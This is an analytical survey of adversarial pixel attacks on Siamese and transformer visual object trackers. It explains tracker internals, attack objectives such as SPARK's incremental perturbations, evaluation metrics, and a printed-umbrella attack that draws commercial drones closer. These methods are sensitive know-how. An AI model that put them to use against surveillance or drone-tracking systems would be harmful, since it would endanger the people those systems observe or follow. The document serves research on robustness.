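# Adversarial attacks on Siamese and transformer single-object visual trackers

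## How Siamese and transformer trackers follow one object

A single-object visual tracker follows one object through a video. A person or a program draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker must draw a box around the same object in every later frame. The object can be anything, from a pedestrian to an ant, and the tracker gets only the box, with no name or category, so developers cannot train a detector for the object beforehand. These trackers are used in video surveillance, human-computer interaction, robot vision and automated driving.

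An adversarial attack on a tracker is a deliberate change to a video's pixels, usually too faint for a viewer to notice, that makes the tracker fail. The tracker's predicted box may drift away from the object, become tiny, or follow a path the attacker chose. The idea comes from image classification, where small perturbations had already fooled otherwise accurate networks. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* that tracking still lacked an attack that was both effective and efficient.

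A Siamese tracker passes a picture of the target and a picture of the current scene through the same network and correlates the two sets of features. A transformer tracker uses attention to relate the two pictures. In each new frame, both trackers cut out a square around the last box, find the part of the square that best matches the target, output a box there, and use that box to cut the next square. All the attacks exploit this loop.

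### One frame of SiamRPN++

The Siamese line goes back to SiamFC, which Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues presented in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (2016). SiamFC uses a network trained in advance to measure how similar two image patches are, and does not update it during tracking. It locates the target but does not predict the shape of its box, and it handles changes in size by searching at five scales. Li, Yan and colleagues removed this multi-scale search in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (2018). Their tracker, SiamRPN, predicts the box directly, using a component borrowed from object detection.

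SiamRPN++ (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) is the deeper successor and the main target of Yan and colleagues' attack. It uses ResNet-50, a standard deep image network, where earlier Siamese trackers used shallow ones. This was difficult because deep networks add padding, a border of zeros around their inputs, which lets them tell where in the picture a feature lies. When every training crop had the target in the middle, the network learned to favour the middle whatever the crop contained. Randomly shifting the target by up to 64 pixels during training fixed this.

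One frame then goes as follows.

In the first frame, the tracker crops a square around the given box, with some margin, and resizes it to 127 by 127 pixels. This crop is the template. The tracker passes the template through the network and keeps the central 7 by 7 cells of the resulting feature grid. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn*, a public implementation, computes these features once and reuses them for the rest of the video.

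The tracker centres a larger square, the search region, on the box it predicted for the previous frame. It cuts this square from the current frame and resizes it to 255 by 255 pixels. It never examines the rest of the frame.

The search region passes through the same ResNet-50 backbone as the template, which outputs a grid of about 31 by 31 cells, one for every 8 pixels in each direction. The tracker takes features from three depths of the network because the shallow layers carry colour and shape, while the deep ones carry more information about what the object is.

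The tracker correlates the template features with the search features by sliding the template over the search region, multiplying the overlapping values at each position and adding up the products. A high sum means this part of the search region resembles the template. SiamRPN++ does this separately for each of 256 feature channels, an operation called depthwise correlation. The SiamRPN++ paper reports that one channel responded strongly to cars and others to people and faces.

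**Score map and regression map.** A few further layers turn the correlation result into two outputs, each on a grid of 25 by 25 positions. At every position the tracker considers five reference boxes of different proportions, known as anchors. That makes 3,125 candidates per frame. The score map holds, for each candidate, a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains the target and not background. The regression map holds four numbers per candidate, which move and stretch the anchor into a proper box. For an anchor with centre (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ, the decoded box is

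x = xₐ + dₓ·wₐ, y = yₐ + d_y·hₐ, w = wₐ·exp(d_w), h = hₐ·exp(d_h).

Yan and colleagues describe the end of the process as picking the position with the highest score and reading off its box. Working code is a little more complicated, in a way that matters to an attacker. Debian's *siamrpnpp.py*, a sample program from the OpenCV vision library, decodes all 3,125 boxes and then adjusts their scores before picking one.

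The first adjustment penalizes candidates whose size or proportions differ from those of the previous box. Let s be the factor by which the size differs and r the factor by which the ratio of width to height differs, both written so that they are at least 1. The program multiplies the candidate's score by exp(−0.04·(r·s − 1)). A candidate twice as large as the previous box, with the same proportions, therefore loses only about 4 per cent of its score. *Ocean*, another Siamese tracker, has a penalty built from the same two ratios.

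The penalty on jumps is much stronger. The program lays a smooth bump over the map, equal to 1 in the centre and 0 at the edge, and computes

final score = 0.56 × penalised score + 0.44 × bump.

A candidate at the edge of the map with the maximum score of 1 ends up at 0.56, and a candidate in the centre beats it with a raw score of 0.22. To make the box jump across the search region, an attacker therefore has to suppress the score at the true position as well as raise one elsewhere. Moving the box in small steps is easier, because the bump falls off gently near the centre and then recentres on the new box.

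The program moves the box straight to the winner's centre but blends the winner's size with the old one. The weight on the new size is 0.4 times the winner's score times its shape penalty. If the last box was 60 pixels wide and the winner, with a score of 0.9, is half as large, the new width is about 50 pixels, instead of 30 without blending. The program keeps each side of the box at least 10 pixels long.

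### The search region follows the last box

The tracker uses its predicted centre to place the search region in the next frame, and its predicted size to set how much of that frame the region covers. The basic loop does not independently check either prediction.

SiamFC's crop rule, which the SiamRPN++ sample program also uses, lets one calculate how much error the loop tolerates. For a box of width w and height h, the rule adds a margin of (w + h)/4 on every side and takes a square with the same area as the enlarged box. For a target of 60 by 40 pixels, the margin is 25 pixels, the enlarged box is 110 by 90, and the square has sides of √9,900, or about 99.5 pixels. The tracker scales that square to 127 pixels wide to make a template. The search region uses the same scale but is 255 pixels wide, so it covers 99.5 × 255/127, or about 200 pixels, of the original frame's width.

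The search region thus extends about 100 pixels to each side of the last predicted centre. If that centre is off by more than 100 pixels horizontally or vertically, the true target's centre lies outside the region. The whole target is outside once the error reaches 130 pixels horizontally or 120 pixels vertically. Tracking gets harder before then. The outermost anchors of SiamRPN++ sit 96 pixels from the middle of the resized crop, which is about 75 pixels in the frame. Beyond 75 pixels, no anchor is centred on the target, and the bump adds nothing to the score of a candidate at the edge.

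Once the target is outside the search region, the tracker still has to return a box, so the sample program picks the best of the 3,125 candidates, however poor they are. It then cuts the next search region around that wrong box. Stopping the attack at this point does not bring the target back into the search region. Yan and colleagues show an attacked video in which the tracker finds the target again only when the target happens to return to the area being searched.

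Size errors feed back in the same way, and an attack that shrinks the box also makes the target's position easier to lose. Suppose that in every frame an attack makes the winning box half as large as the last one, with a score of 0.9. Even with the smoothing, a box of 60 by 40 pixels shrinks to the minimum of 10 by 10 within about ten frames. The crop rule then gives a search region 40 pixels wide, so an error of 20 pixels in the centre is enough to push the target's centre out of it.

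Most trackers, like SiamRPN++, assume that a target's position and scale change smoothly, search a small window, and penalise large changes, according to *GlobalTrack*, which describes a tracker that searches the whole frame. Even without an attacker, they lose targets that move abruptly or leave the scene for a while. A wider window helps partly. According to Yan and colleagues, Siamese trackers in long-term settings can switch from a 255-pixel crop to an 831-pixel one, which would cover about 650 pixels of the frame for the 60 by 40 pixel target.

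### Transformer trackers

Transformer trackers replace the correlation step. They keep the rest of the loop, including the search region cut around the last box.

Attention works on tokens, vectors that each describe a small patch of an image. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares the token's query with the keys of a set of tokens and takes a weighted average of their values, with larger weights where query and key agree:

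Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of a key. In self-attention all the tokens come from the same picture. In cross-attention the queries come from one picture and the keys and values from another, so that search-region tokens can take up information from the template. Correlation multiplies two feature grids in a fixed way, whereas attention computes its weights afresh from the content of both pictures.

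Chen, Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced TransT in *Transformer Tracking*, arguing that correlation is a local, linear comparison that loses information about what the object is. Like a Siamese tracker, TransT first extracts features from the template and search region in separate streams, using a ResNet-50. Four fusion layers then apply self-attention within each stream and cross-attention between the streams, and a final cross-attention merges the template information into the search features. The search region has four times the side length of the target. If the target's side is taken as the average of 60 and 40 pixels, the search region's side is again 200 pixels.

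TransT's output resembles that of SiamRPN++. For every position in the search region, a classification head scores target against background and a regression head gives a box. The network predicts box coordinates directly, without anchors. A window penalty then favours candidates near the centre, much as in SiamRPN++.

*MixFormer* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) departs further from the Siamese layout by dropping the separate streams and putting the template and search region tokens into one sequence. Each layer extracts features and matches the two images at the same time. A template of 128 by 128 pixels ends up as 64 tokens, and a search region of 320 by 320 pixels ends up as 400.

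In the efficient version of MixFormer, search tokens attend to template tokens, but template tokens attend only to other template tokens. Cui and colleagues did this to save computation and to keep distracting objects in the scene from affecting the template. It also prevents a perturbation in the search region from altering the template features within that frame.

MixFormer's usual head then predicts two probability maps, one for the top-left corner of the box and one for the bottom-right. The tracker takes the average position under each map as that corner. This produces a single box, so there are no candidates to rank, and the tracker applies no penalty afterwards for jumps or size changes.

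OSTrack also combines feature extraction and matching in one network. According to *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024), information flows in both directions between the template and the search region, so the search region influences the template features too.

ROMTrack, as Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe it, keeps two versions of the template. One passes through self-attention alone and describes only the target, while the other, the hybrid template, mixes with the search region. ROMTrack saves the hybrid template features from every layer and feeds them into the next frame as "variation tokens", so the network can follow gradual changes in the target's appearance. In their notation, the variation token at layer k and time t is the hybrid template from the previous frame, vt(k, t) =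 ht(k, t−1). These tokens carry information between frames in addition to the box's position and size, so any change a perturbed frame makes to the hybrid template directly enters the next frame's computation.

A tracker's output format affects which attacks can be used against it, because many older attacks rely on scored candidate boxes. They compute gradients that lower the scores of candidates on the target, raise the scores of others, or distort the candidates' boxes. SiamRPN++ and TransT output such candidates, while MixFormer outputs one box and, through a separate module, one confidence score for that box. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues group ROMTrack with MixFormer and conclude that attacks built on classification and regression labels cannot easily be applied to these trackers. They do not say whether OSTrack belongs in the same group.

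ROMTrack may still compute a score map before it outputs its single box. The ROMTrack paper describes a centre-based head, and heads of that type usually work from a map of scores for the object's centre. MixFormer's corner maps are also probability maps that gradients can pass through. The old loss functions are awkward to apply to these newer trackers, but that doesn't mean an attacker has no gradient to use.

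Transformer trackers had overtaken Siamese trackers on clean video by 2022. On TrackingNet, a benchmark with 511 test videos, Li and colleagues reported a normalised precision of 80.0 per cent for SiamRPN++ in 2018. Normalised precision measures how close the centre of the predicted box is to the true centre, relative to the target's size. Cui and colleagues reported 88.9 per cent for the largest MixFormer in 2022, along with the best results of the time on four other benchmarks. In 2024 Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues still described transformer trackers as ahead of other deep trackers. These results do not establish which design leads in 2025 or 2026. However, an attack tested only on SiamRPN++ has succeeded only against a tracker that was well behind the leaders by 2022.

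### Fixed templates, online templates and discriminative trackers

SiamFC and SiamRPN++ use the template from the first frame throughout the video. Bertinetto and colleagues tried blending in features from later frames but found little gain. A fixed template can become a poor match when the object turns, deforms or moves into shadow. Li and colleagues report that their tracker, SiamRPN++, had the best overall score of those they compared on the VOT2018 benchmark, but its failure rate was 0.234, against 0.140 for the best tracker on that measure. They attribute part of this weakness to the fixed template and credit the more robust trackers' advantage to online updating.

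Many later trackers therefore add an online template, a crop from the tracker's own later predictions. MixFormer feeds the original template and one or more online templates into the network together. A score prediction module compares the predicted target with the original template and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Crops that score below 0.5 are considered unreliable. MixFormer updates its online templates only at set intervals, using the crop with the highest confidence since the last update. *High-Performance Transformer Tracking* (2022) also extends TransT to several templates, in a version named TransT-M.

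The quality of an online template depends on the box it came from. If the box has drifted onto the background, the tracker may store background as the target, which the confidence check is meant to prevent. Updating the template can also help after an attack, for instance by replacing a corrupted one.

Discriminative trackers take adaptation further by fitting a classifier, while they run, to separate the particular target from its background, whereas Siamese trackers measure how much each place resembles the template. Yan and colleagues count ATOM and its successor DiMP as discriminative trackers. DiMP has two components. The first is the classifier, which produces a map of where the target's centre probably lies. A trained module predicts the classifier's weights from the target and its surroundings. The second component estimates how well candidate boxes would overlap the target, measured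 by IoU (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover), and refines the box to increase that estimate. DiMP can update its classifier during the video, using both the target and the background. It still searches only a window around its previous prediction, so a large enough error in the box puts the target outside that window.

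## What an attack experiment assumes and measures

In most of these experiments, the attacker can change the pixels of every frame after the camera records it and before the tracker receives it. Outside a laboratory, the attacker would need to control the camera's software, the stored video or the link between camera and tracker. The attacker usually also knows a good deal about the tracker.

### What the attacker knows and can do

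Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested in *SPARK* how much some of this knowledge helps an attacker. Their attack uses the tracker's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the candidates' scores. It also uses the template and the tracker's previous box. They attacked a SiamRPN++ tracker with a small backbone, AlexNet, on the 100 videos of the OTB100 benchmark. Without an attack, the tracker placed its box close to the target in 85.3 per cent of frames. With full access, the attack lowered that figure by 78.9 percentage points.

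Guo and colleagues then withheld the template. The attacker ran an object detector on the first frame and guessed that the target was the object nearest the centre, and the drop was still 71.0 points. When they withheld the previous box instead, the attacker had to rely on its own copy of the tracker and perturb the region that copy was searching, and the drop was 67.7 points. Both restrictions had a larger effect on attacks that steered the box along a chosen path. The success rate of these attacks fell from 74.6 per cent to 50.6 per cent without the template and 46.2 per cent without the previous box. The attacker had access to the gradients throughout. Guessing the central object would presumably work less well in a crowded scene.

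A white-box attack uses the gradients of the tracker it targets. Black-box attacks work without those gradients and are either query attacks or transfer attacks. A query attack uses only the target tracker's output boxes. The attacker submits several altered versions of a frame, checks how the box changes and keeps the alterations that help the attack. The attacker must therefore be able to run the tracker repeatedly on one frame before it moves to the next. A transfer attack computes its perturbation on a different tracker and assumes that both trackers will respond to it similarly.

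The same method can be a white-box attack in one paper and a transfer attack in another. Yan and colleagues trained their perturbation generators with the gradients of SiamRPN++, so their attack on that tracker is white-box, although the generators need no gradients once trained. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used the trained generators against transformer trackers, which is a transfer attack.

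On live video, the attacker also has to finish before the next frame arrives, which leaves 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and can neither alter past frames nor see future ones. Experiments on stored video don't have this time limit. Guo and colleagues' attack took 41 milliseconds per frame against the AlexNet tracker and 156 against a version with ResNet-50, while the trackers themselves took 9 and 42. Query attacks can be far slower. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues report that one of them, the IoU attack, sometimes had not finished a single video after 48 hours.

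### When an attack counts as a success

Guo and colleagues define success frame by frame. Let bₜ be the box that the tracker outputs on the clean frame t, and bₜᵃ the box it outputs on the perturbed one. An untargeted attack succeeds if

IoU(bₜᵃ, bₜ) = 0 for every frame t,

that is, if the two boxes never overlap. A targeted attack has to send the box along a path of points pₜ, and succeeds if

centre(bₜᵃ) = pₜ for every frame t.

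No attack in their experiments meets either condition on every frame, so they score attacks by counting frames. For targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of frames in which the centre of the box lies less than 20 pixels from the chosen point. For untargeted attacks, they measure the fall in precision rather than the number of frames with zero overlap. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the box lies less than 20 pixels from the centre of the annotated target.

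This substitution matters for very large and very small targets. If the box around a 60 by 40 pixel target slides 25 pixels sideways, it still overlaps the correct box with an IoU of 0.41, but precision counts the target as lost. If the box around a 10 by 10 pixel target slides 15 pixels, it no longer overlaps the correct box, but precision counts the target as found. Precision also compares the attacked box with the annotation, whereas the formal definition compares it with the tracker's own clean prediction, which may already be wrong.

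The targeted success rate can count hits that the attack did not cause. Guo and colleagues built each target path by moving the chosen point a random 1 to 10 pixels per frame. Such a path can pass within 20 pixels of the real object, where an unattacked tracker would also score a hit. Their tables do not give this background rate for an unattacked tracker. Perturbations transferred from one tracker to another scored between 6.2 and 6.7 per cent in all six pairings they tried, which may be little more than the background rate.

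### Precision, overlap and restarts

Precision at 20 pixels is easy to compute but ignores the size of the box. An attack that shrinks the box around the 60 by 40 target to 10 by 10, without moving its centre, does not change precision, but the IoU falls to 0.04. Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan (2015), in *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited*, give another reason to prefer overlap. Once the box has drifted onto the background, the overlap stays at zero, while the centre error can grow without limit and dominate an average.

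Benchmarks report overlap in several forms. The success rate at 0.5 is the share of frames with an IoU above 0.5, and GOT-10k, a benchmark with 180 test videos, also reports the rate at 0.75. The success plot shows this share for every threshold from 0 to 1, and papers often report the area under its curve as "success" or AUC. This area equals the average overlap, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same measurement twice. For example, a frame with an IoU of 0.6 passes every threshold below 0.6 and fails the rest, so it adds 0.6 to the area before averaging.

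The meaning of a tracking score depends on what the protocol does after the tracker fails. In one-pass evaluation, the usual protocol for OTB100, GOT-10k and UAV123 (123 videos filmed from drones or simulated), the tracker starts on the first frame and runs to the end without help. If a tracker holds an overlap of 0.8 until it permanently loses the target in a 1,000-frame video, its average overlap is 0.08 if it fails after frame 100 and 0.72 if it fails after frame 900. Kristan, Matas and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers*, object that this punishes early failures far more than late ones. In an attack experiment, a perturbation that makes the tracker lose the target once near the start gets credit for the whole video. That may fairly represent a system that nobody supervises, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

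VOT, a yearly tracking challenge, instead restarts the tracker after each failure. Under the protocol that Kristan and colleagues describe, a failure occurs when the overlap falls to zero, and the evaluation software restarts the tracker five frames later with a correct box. Accuracy is the average overlap while tracking succeeds, leaving out the first ten frames after each restart. Robustness is the number of failures, so a lower number is better. A restart also gives the tracker a new template, which an attack computed from the original first frame was not designed for.

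Since 2020, VOT has started trackers from several fixed points in each video, called anchors. These are unrelated to the anchor boxes of SiamRPN++. Robustness is now the share of the video that the tracker follows successfully, so higher is better. Expected average overlap combines accuracy and robustness. *Beyond standard benchmarks* (2016) describes it as an estimate of the average overlap that a tracker would reach on a typical short video without restarts.

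Accuracy alone can mislead under attack. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack on a version of TransT that also outlines the target's shape, the accuracy of its boxes rose from 0.472 to 0.495, while robustness fell from 0.772 to 0.569. Accuracy probably rose because the attack made the tracker fail on the harder frames, which then dropped out of the average.

Papers that test on a benchmark don't always report its standard measures. Guo and colleagues, for example, report precision on the 60 videos of VOT2018 instead of VOT's own measures.

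### Three ways to compare two trackers

Comparisons also depend on how one subtracts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Clean average overlap | Under attack | Absolute drop | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker A | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Tracker B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |

B looks more robust by absolute drop, while A looks more robust by percentage drop and has the higher score under attack. If the attack had lowered B's score only to 0.30, B's drop would be 25%, and B would look more robust by both measures. A would still follow its target better under attack, with a score of 0.42.

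Someone choosing a tracker for use under attack would care most about its score when attacked. The percentage drop is more useful for judging whether a design resists attacks, because it accounts for differences in clean scores. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues compute it as 100 × (clean − attacked)/clean. Guo and colleagues appear to report absolute drops in precision, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

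### How large the perturbation is

An attack that replaced the whole frame with noise would defeat any tracker, so papers also report how much the attacker changed. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The most common limit, written ε, is the maximum change the attacker may make to any one of these values. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested two gradient attacks whose original setting for ε was 10, or about 4 per cent of the range.

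The stated limit does not always cover the whole perturbation. In Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues' pseudocode for SPARK, ε bounds only what the attack adds at the current step. The attack then adds the stored contributions of up to 30 earlier frames, so the total can exceed ε.

Guo and colleagues report the mean absolute perturbation. For D videos of K frames, with M pixels per frame and C colour channels, it is

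MAP = (1/DK) Σ_d Σ_k (1/MC) Σ_i Σ_c |E_{k,d}(i,c)|,

where E_{k,d}(i,c) is the change to channel c of pixel i in frame k of video d. A value of 1 can mean a change of one unit everywhere, which nobody would see, or a change of 100 units in one pixel out of a hundred, which would look like scattered specks. The choice of pixels to average over matters too. A search region of 200 by 200 pixels covers about 4 per cent of a frame of 1,280 by 720. A change of 10 units throughout that region gives a mean of 10 over the region but only 0.43 over the frame.

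Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the clean and perturbed images patch by patch, and equals 1 (100 per cent) when the images are identical. It comes closer to what a viewer notices, but an average over a video can hide conspicuous frames. On one VOT video attacked with SPARK, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues measured an SSIM of 99.95 per cent for one frame but below 50 per cent for between 7 and 14 others, depending on ε. Neither MAP nor SSIM replaces showing people the video and asking whether they see anything wrong.

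### What recorded video cannot show

In a digital test, the tracker receives exactly the pixels that the attacker computed. In a physical attack, the attacker can change only the surfaces in the scene, which the camera records from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and with its own noise and compression. A perturbation of a few units per pixel may not survive these conditions, and a digital test gives no evidence either way.

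In recorded video, the tracker's output also cannot change where the camera points. On a drone that follows a person, a wrong bounding box changes the flight path, which changes what the camera films next. The error may grow as the drone moves, or an operator may notice and correct it. Success on a benchmark video therefore does not show that an attack would misdirect a machine.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *FlyTrap*. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker's box shrink, so that a drone that judges distance by the size of the box flies closer. Only one of their umbrellas worked. In ten flights with each of three commercial drones, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in six flights, a DJI Neo to within half a metre in six, and a HoverAir to within half a metre in eight.

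## Perturbations computed frame by frame from the tracker's gradients

An attacker with access to the tracker's gradients can compute a new perturbation for every frame. Doing this quickly enough, and with small enough changes, is difficult over hundreds of frames.

### Image attacks applied to single frames

Guo and colleagues began their work on SPARK with a pilot study of three attacks that other researchers had developed for still images. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. If f is a quantity the attacker wants to reduce, every colour value in the frame X moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

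X′ = X − ε·sign(∇f(X)).

BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, finds the perturbation by solving an optimisation problem that balances the attack's success against the size of the change.

The pilot tested a targeted attack on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++ using the OTB100 videos. In one condition, the attacker computed a new perturbation for every frame, with ten iterations for BIM and C&W. In the other two, the attacker computed perturbations for only about a tenth of the frames, chosen at random in one condition and at fixed intervals in the other, and reused each one until the next chosen frame.

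| | Success, new perturbation every frame | Success, random tenth of frames | Success, every tenth frame | Mean absolute perturbation, every frame | Time per frame, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.0% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 1.24 | 56 ms |
| BIM | 69.6% | 17.8% | 53.7% | 5.88 | 326 ms |
| C&W | 57.7% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 1.31 | 264 ms |

FGSM's 8 per cent hit rate is barely above the 6 to 7 per cent that may be due to chance. BIM and C&W hit the chosen point in most frames when they started afresh each time, but they were far too slow for live video. BIM's perturbations were also large enough to see.

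BIM and C&W lost most of their success when they reused perturbations at random intervals. BIM did much better at fixed intervals, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that perturbations transfer somewhat between neighbouring frames. Part of the gap comes from the schedule. When each frame has a one-in-ten chance of getting a new perturbation, 35 per cent of frames receive one at least ten frames old, which never happens at fixed intervals.

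Ten iterations on every tenth frame should average one per frame, but the study lists 4.6 for BIM at fixed intervals and 0.95 for random selection. The running times also differ by a factor of nearly five, so the 4.6 is probably not a misprint. The fixed-interval attack seems to have used much more computation, and its 53.7 per cent probably overstates how well a perturbation keeps working over ten frames.

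Perturbations quickly lose their effect when reused on later frames, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the changing scene. In one example, they cropped every frame around the annotated target to keep it centered, and the reused perturbations still worked only on the frames the attacker had computed them for. A badly placed search region therefore cannot fully explain the loss.

The attacker fits the perturbation to the edges and textures underneath it. When the target turns or moves against its background, the same perturbation covers different content. This may weaken C&W more than BIM, because C&W looks for a small perturbation that only just succeeds.

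A targeted attack has a further problem because the target point also moves. In the main experiments, it moved 1 to 10 pixels per frame. If the pilot used similar paths, an old perturbation could steer the box exactly to the point it was computed for and still leave the box more than the permitted 20 pixels from the new point.

### Two objectives built from the candidates' scores

The quantity f differs between the two goals. Let b* be the box that the tracker chooses on the clean frame, and let y* be the score that the same candidate receives on the perturbed frame. Every other candidate i has a box bᵢ and a score yᵢ. For an untargeted attack, Guo and colleagues use

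f_U = y* − max{yᵢ : IoU(bᵢ, b*) = 0},

and for a targeted attack that should put the box at the point pₜ,

f_T = y* − max{yᵢ : centre(bᵢ) = pₜ}.

Suppose the original candidate scores 0.95 and the best candidate elsewhere scores 0.10, so f_U is 0.85. Reducing f_U lowers the first score and raises the second. If the scores reach 0.40 and 0.45, f_U is −0.05.

Guo and colleagues state that f is negative exactly when the attack succeeds, which is slightly too strong. Even when f is negative, a neighbour of the original box might still score 0.60, and the tracker would then pick it and stay on the target.

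The formulas also leave out the tracker's penalty on jumps. With the weighting in the SiamRPN++ sample program, a candidate's score of 0.45 at the edge of the map becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.40 in the centre becomes 0.66. If the attack works on raw scores, as the formulas suggest, f must fall well below zero before the box jumps to the edge.

### SPARK adds a small change to the last perturbation

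SPARK still optimises on every frame, but it starts from the previous frame's perturbation. If Eₜ is the full perturbation on frame t and Δₜ is the new increment, then

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + Δₜ,

and the attack minimises

f(Xₜ + Eₜ₋₁ + Δₜ) + λ·‖Γ‖₂,₁.

Here Γ contains the increments since the last restart, and λ is 0.00001. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the old perturbation is a good starting point even when it no longer works by itself. A few more iterations usually make it work again.

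The schedule repeats every 30 frames, or about one second of ordinary video. At frames 30, 60, 90 and so on, the attack discards its stored increments and runs 10 iterations from scratch. On each of the next 29 frames, it adds up the stored increments and runs 2 iterations. The average is (10 + 29 × 2)/30, or about 2.3 iterations per frame, compared with 10 in the pilot.

The L2,1 term is meant to keep the increments sparse. In the form commonly used for video, it takes the ordinary length of each frame's increment and adds the lengths:

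‖Γ‖₂,₁ = Σ_τ ‖Δ_τ‖₂.

The L2,1 penalty is 2 whether one frame has an increment of length 2 and the next has none, or both frames have increments of length 1. A penalty on squared lengths would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it would favour spreading the changes over both frames. The L2,1 penalty also keeps shrinking small increments until they vanish. Guo and colleagues show increments that become sparser over the cycle, both across the image and over time, but their ablation does not vary λ, so the penalty's contribution is unclear.

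Each iteration changes a colour value by 0.3, and the attack then clips the result. If that step is on the usual scale of 0 to 255, two iterations change it by at most 0.6 per frame. A pixel pushed the same way throughout a cycle could change by about 20 units before clipping. The average change was much smaller, between 1 and 2 units in the OTB100 tests.

Guo and colleagues also varied how many earlier increments the attack kept, from 5 to 30. Each extension increased both targeted success and the mean perturbation, but the perturbation grew by less each time, so the longer memory was worth the added visibility.

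### Results for three backbones

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues ran the older attacks on a similar iteration schedule. They also added MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that accumulates past gradients to steady its direction, and an attack designed for action recognition. The table shows results on OTB100. The untargeted figures are percentage-point drops in precision, and "best rival" is the strongest of the other attacks in each column.

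| SiamRPN++ backbone | Clean precision | Untargeted drop, SPARK | Untargeted drop, best rival | Targeted success, SPARK | Targeted success, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.3% | 78.9 | 72.1 | 74.6% | 41.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.4% | 54.1 | 42.3 | 51.4% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 29.8 | 31.9 | 23.8% | 18.8% |

SPARK's largest advantage is in targeted attacks on the AlexNet tracker. When the goal is only to make that tracker lose its target, BIM does almost as well, although its mean perturbation is twice as large (2.17 against 1.04). Against the ResNet-50 tracker, MI-FGSM causes a slightly larger drop than SPARK with a perturbation of nearly the same size. The results therefore strongly support reusing increments to steer a weak tracker, but offer little support for doing so to make the ResNet-50 tracker lose its target on OTB100. On VOT2018, SPARK causes a larger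 drop than MI-FGSM against the same ResNet-50 tracker (54.3 points against 41.8).

The study gives two different results for the targeted attack on AlexNet. The comparison with the pilot lists a success rate of 78.9 per cent and a mean perturbation of 1.04, while the main results list 74.6 per cent and 1.36. The first pair is identical to the *untargeted* result in the main table, so it looks like a copying error, and 74.6 per cent is the safer figure. With the main-table figures, SPARK's success rate is still higher than that of the pilot's every-frame BIM, by 5 percentage points instead of 9, but its mean perturbation is no longer the smallest, since C&W averaged 1.31.

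### Losing the target is easier than steering the box

The two SPARK columns measure different things, so their similar values, particularly for AlexNet, are not directly comparable. An untargeted drop cannot exceed the tracker's clean precision, which is below 100 per cent because the tracker had already lost the target in some frames. It is fairer to compare shares of all frames. SPARK's untargeted attack left the box at least 20 pixels from the target in 93.6 per cent of frames for AlexNet, 67.7 for MobileNetV2 and 42.0 for ResNet-50. The targeted attack put the box within 20 pixels of the chosen point in 74.6, 51.4 and 23.8 per cent of frames. Neither share would be zero without an attack, because the three trackers already missed the target in 12 to 15 per cent of frames and some targeted hits happen by chance.

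The gap between making a tracker lose its target and steering it is clearer for SiamDW, a Siamese tracker with a different backbone design. Guo and colleagues ran SPARK on it without changing the attack's settings. Precision for one version fell from 81.7 to 7.5 per cent, but the targeted attack succeeded in only 29.4 per cent of frames. For another version, precision fell from 83.0 to 24.9 per cent and targeted success was 21.5 per cent.

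The objectives explain part of this. If every candidate were the same size as the 60 by 40 pixel target from earlier, about 1,900 of SiamRPN++'s 3,125 candidates would not overlap the correct box, and raising the score of any one of them would serve the untargeted goal. The untargeted attack can therefore work on whichever of these is already closest to winning, while the targeted attack has to promote the five or so candidates centred on its chosen point, even if they lie on blank road.

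A single targeted step can be as easy as an untargeted one, because the tracker favours small movements. A chosen point a few pixels away benefits from this, whereas a box that does not overlap the target lies far out, where the tracker penalises it. Steering is hard because it has to be repeated. Once an untargeted attack has pushed the target out of the search region, the tracker keeps missing it without much further perturbation. A targeted attack has to succeed again on the next frame, and if the box strays far enough, the chosen point can itself fall outside the search region.

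The tests that restricted the attacker's knowledge fit this account, since withholding the template or the tracker's previous box weakened the targeted attack far more than the untargeted one. An imprecise perturbation can still move the box off the tracked object, but it usually fails to move the box to a chosen point.

Longer and more varied videos made both goals harder to achieve against AlexNet. On UAV123, precision fell by 43.6 points from 76.9 per cent, and targeted success was 54.8 per cent. On LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, precision was only 43.5 per cent before any attack and fell by 38.2 points, and targeted success was 48.9 per cent.

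### RTAA attacks every candidate's label and box

*Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents another untargeted attack, RTAA, which uses the tracker's training loss with false labels. This loss measures errors over many candidates, whereas the previous approach looks for one rival to the winning box.

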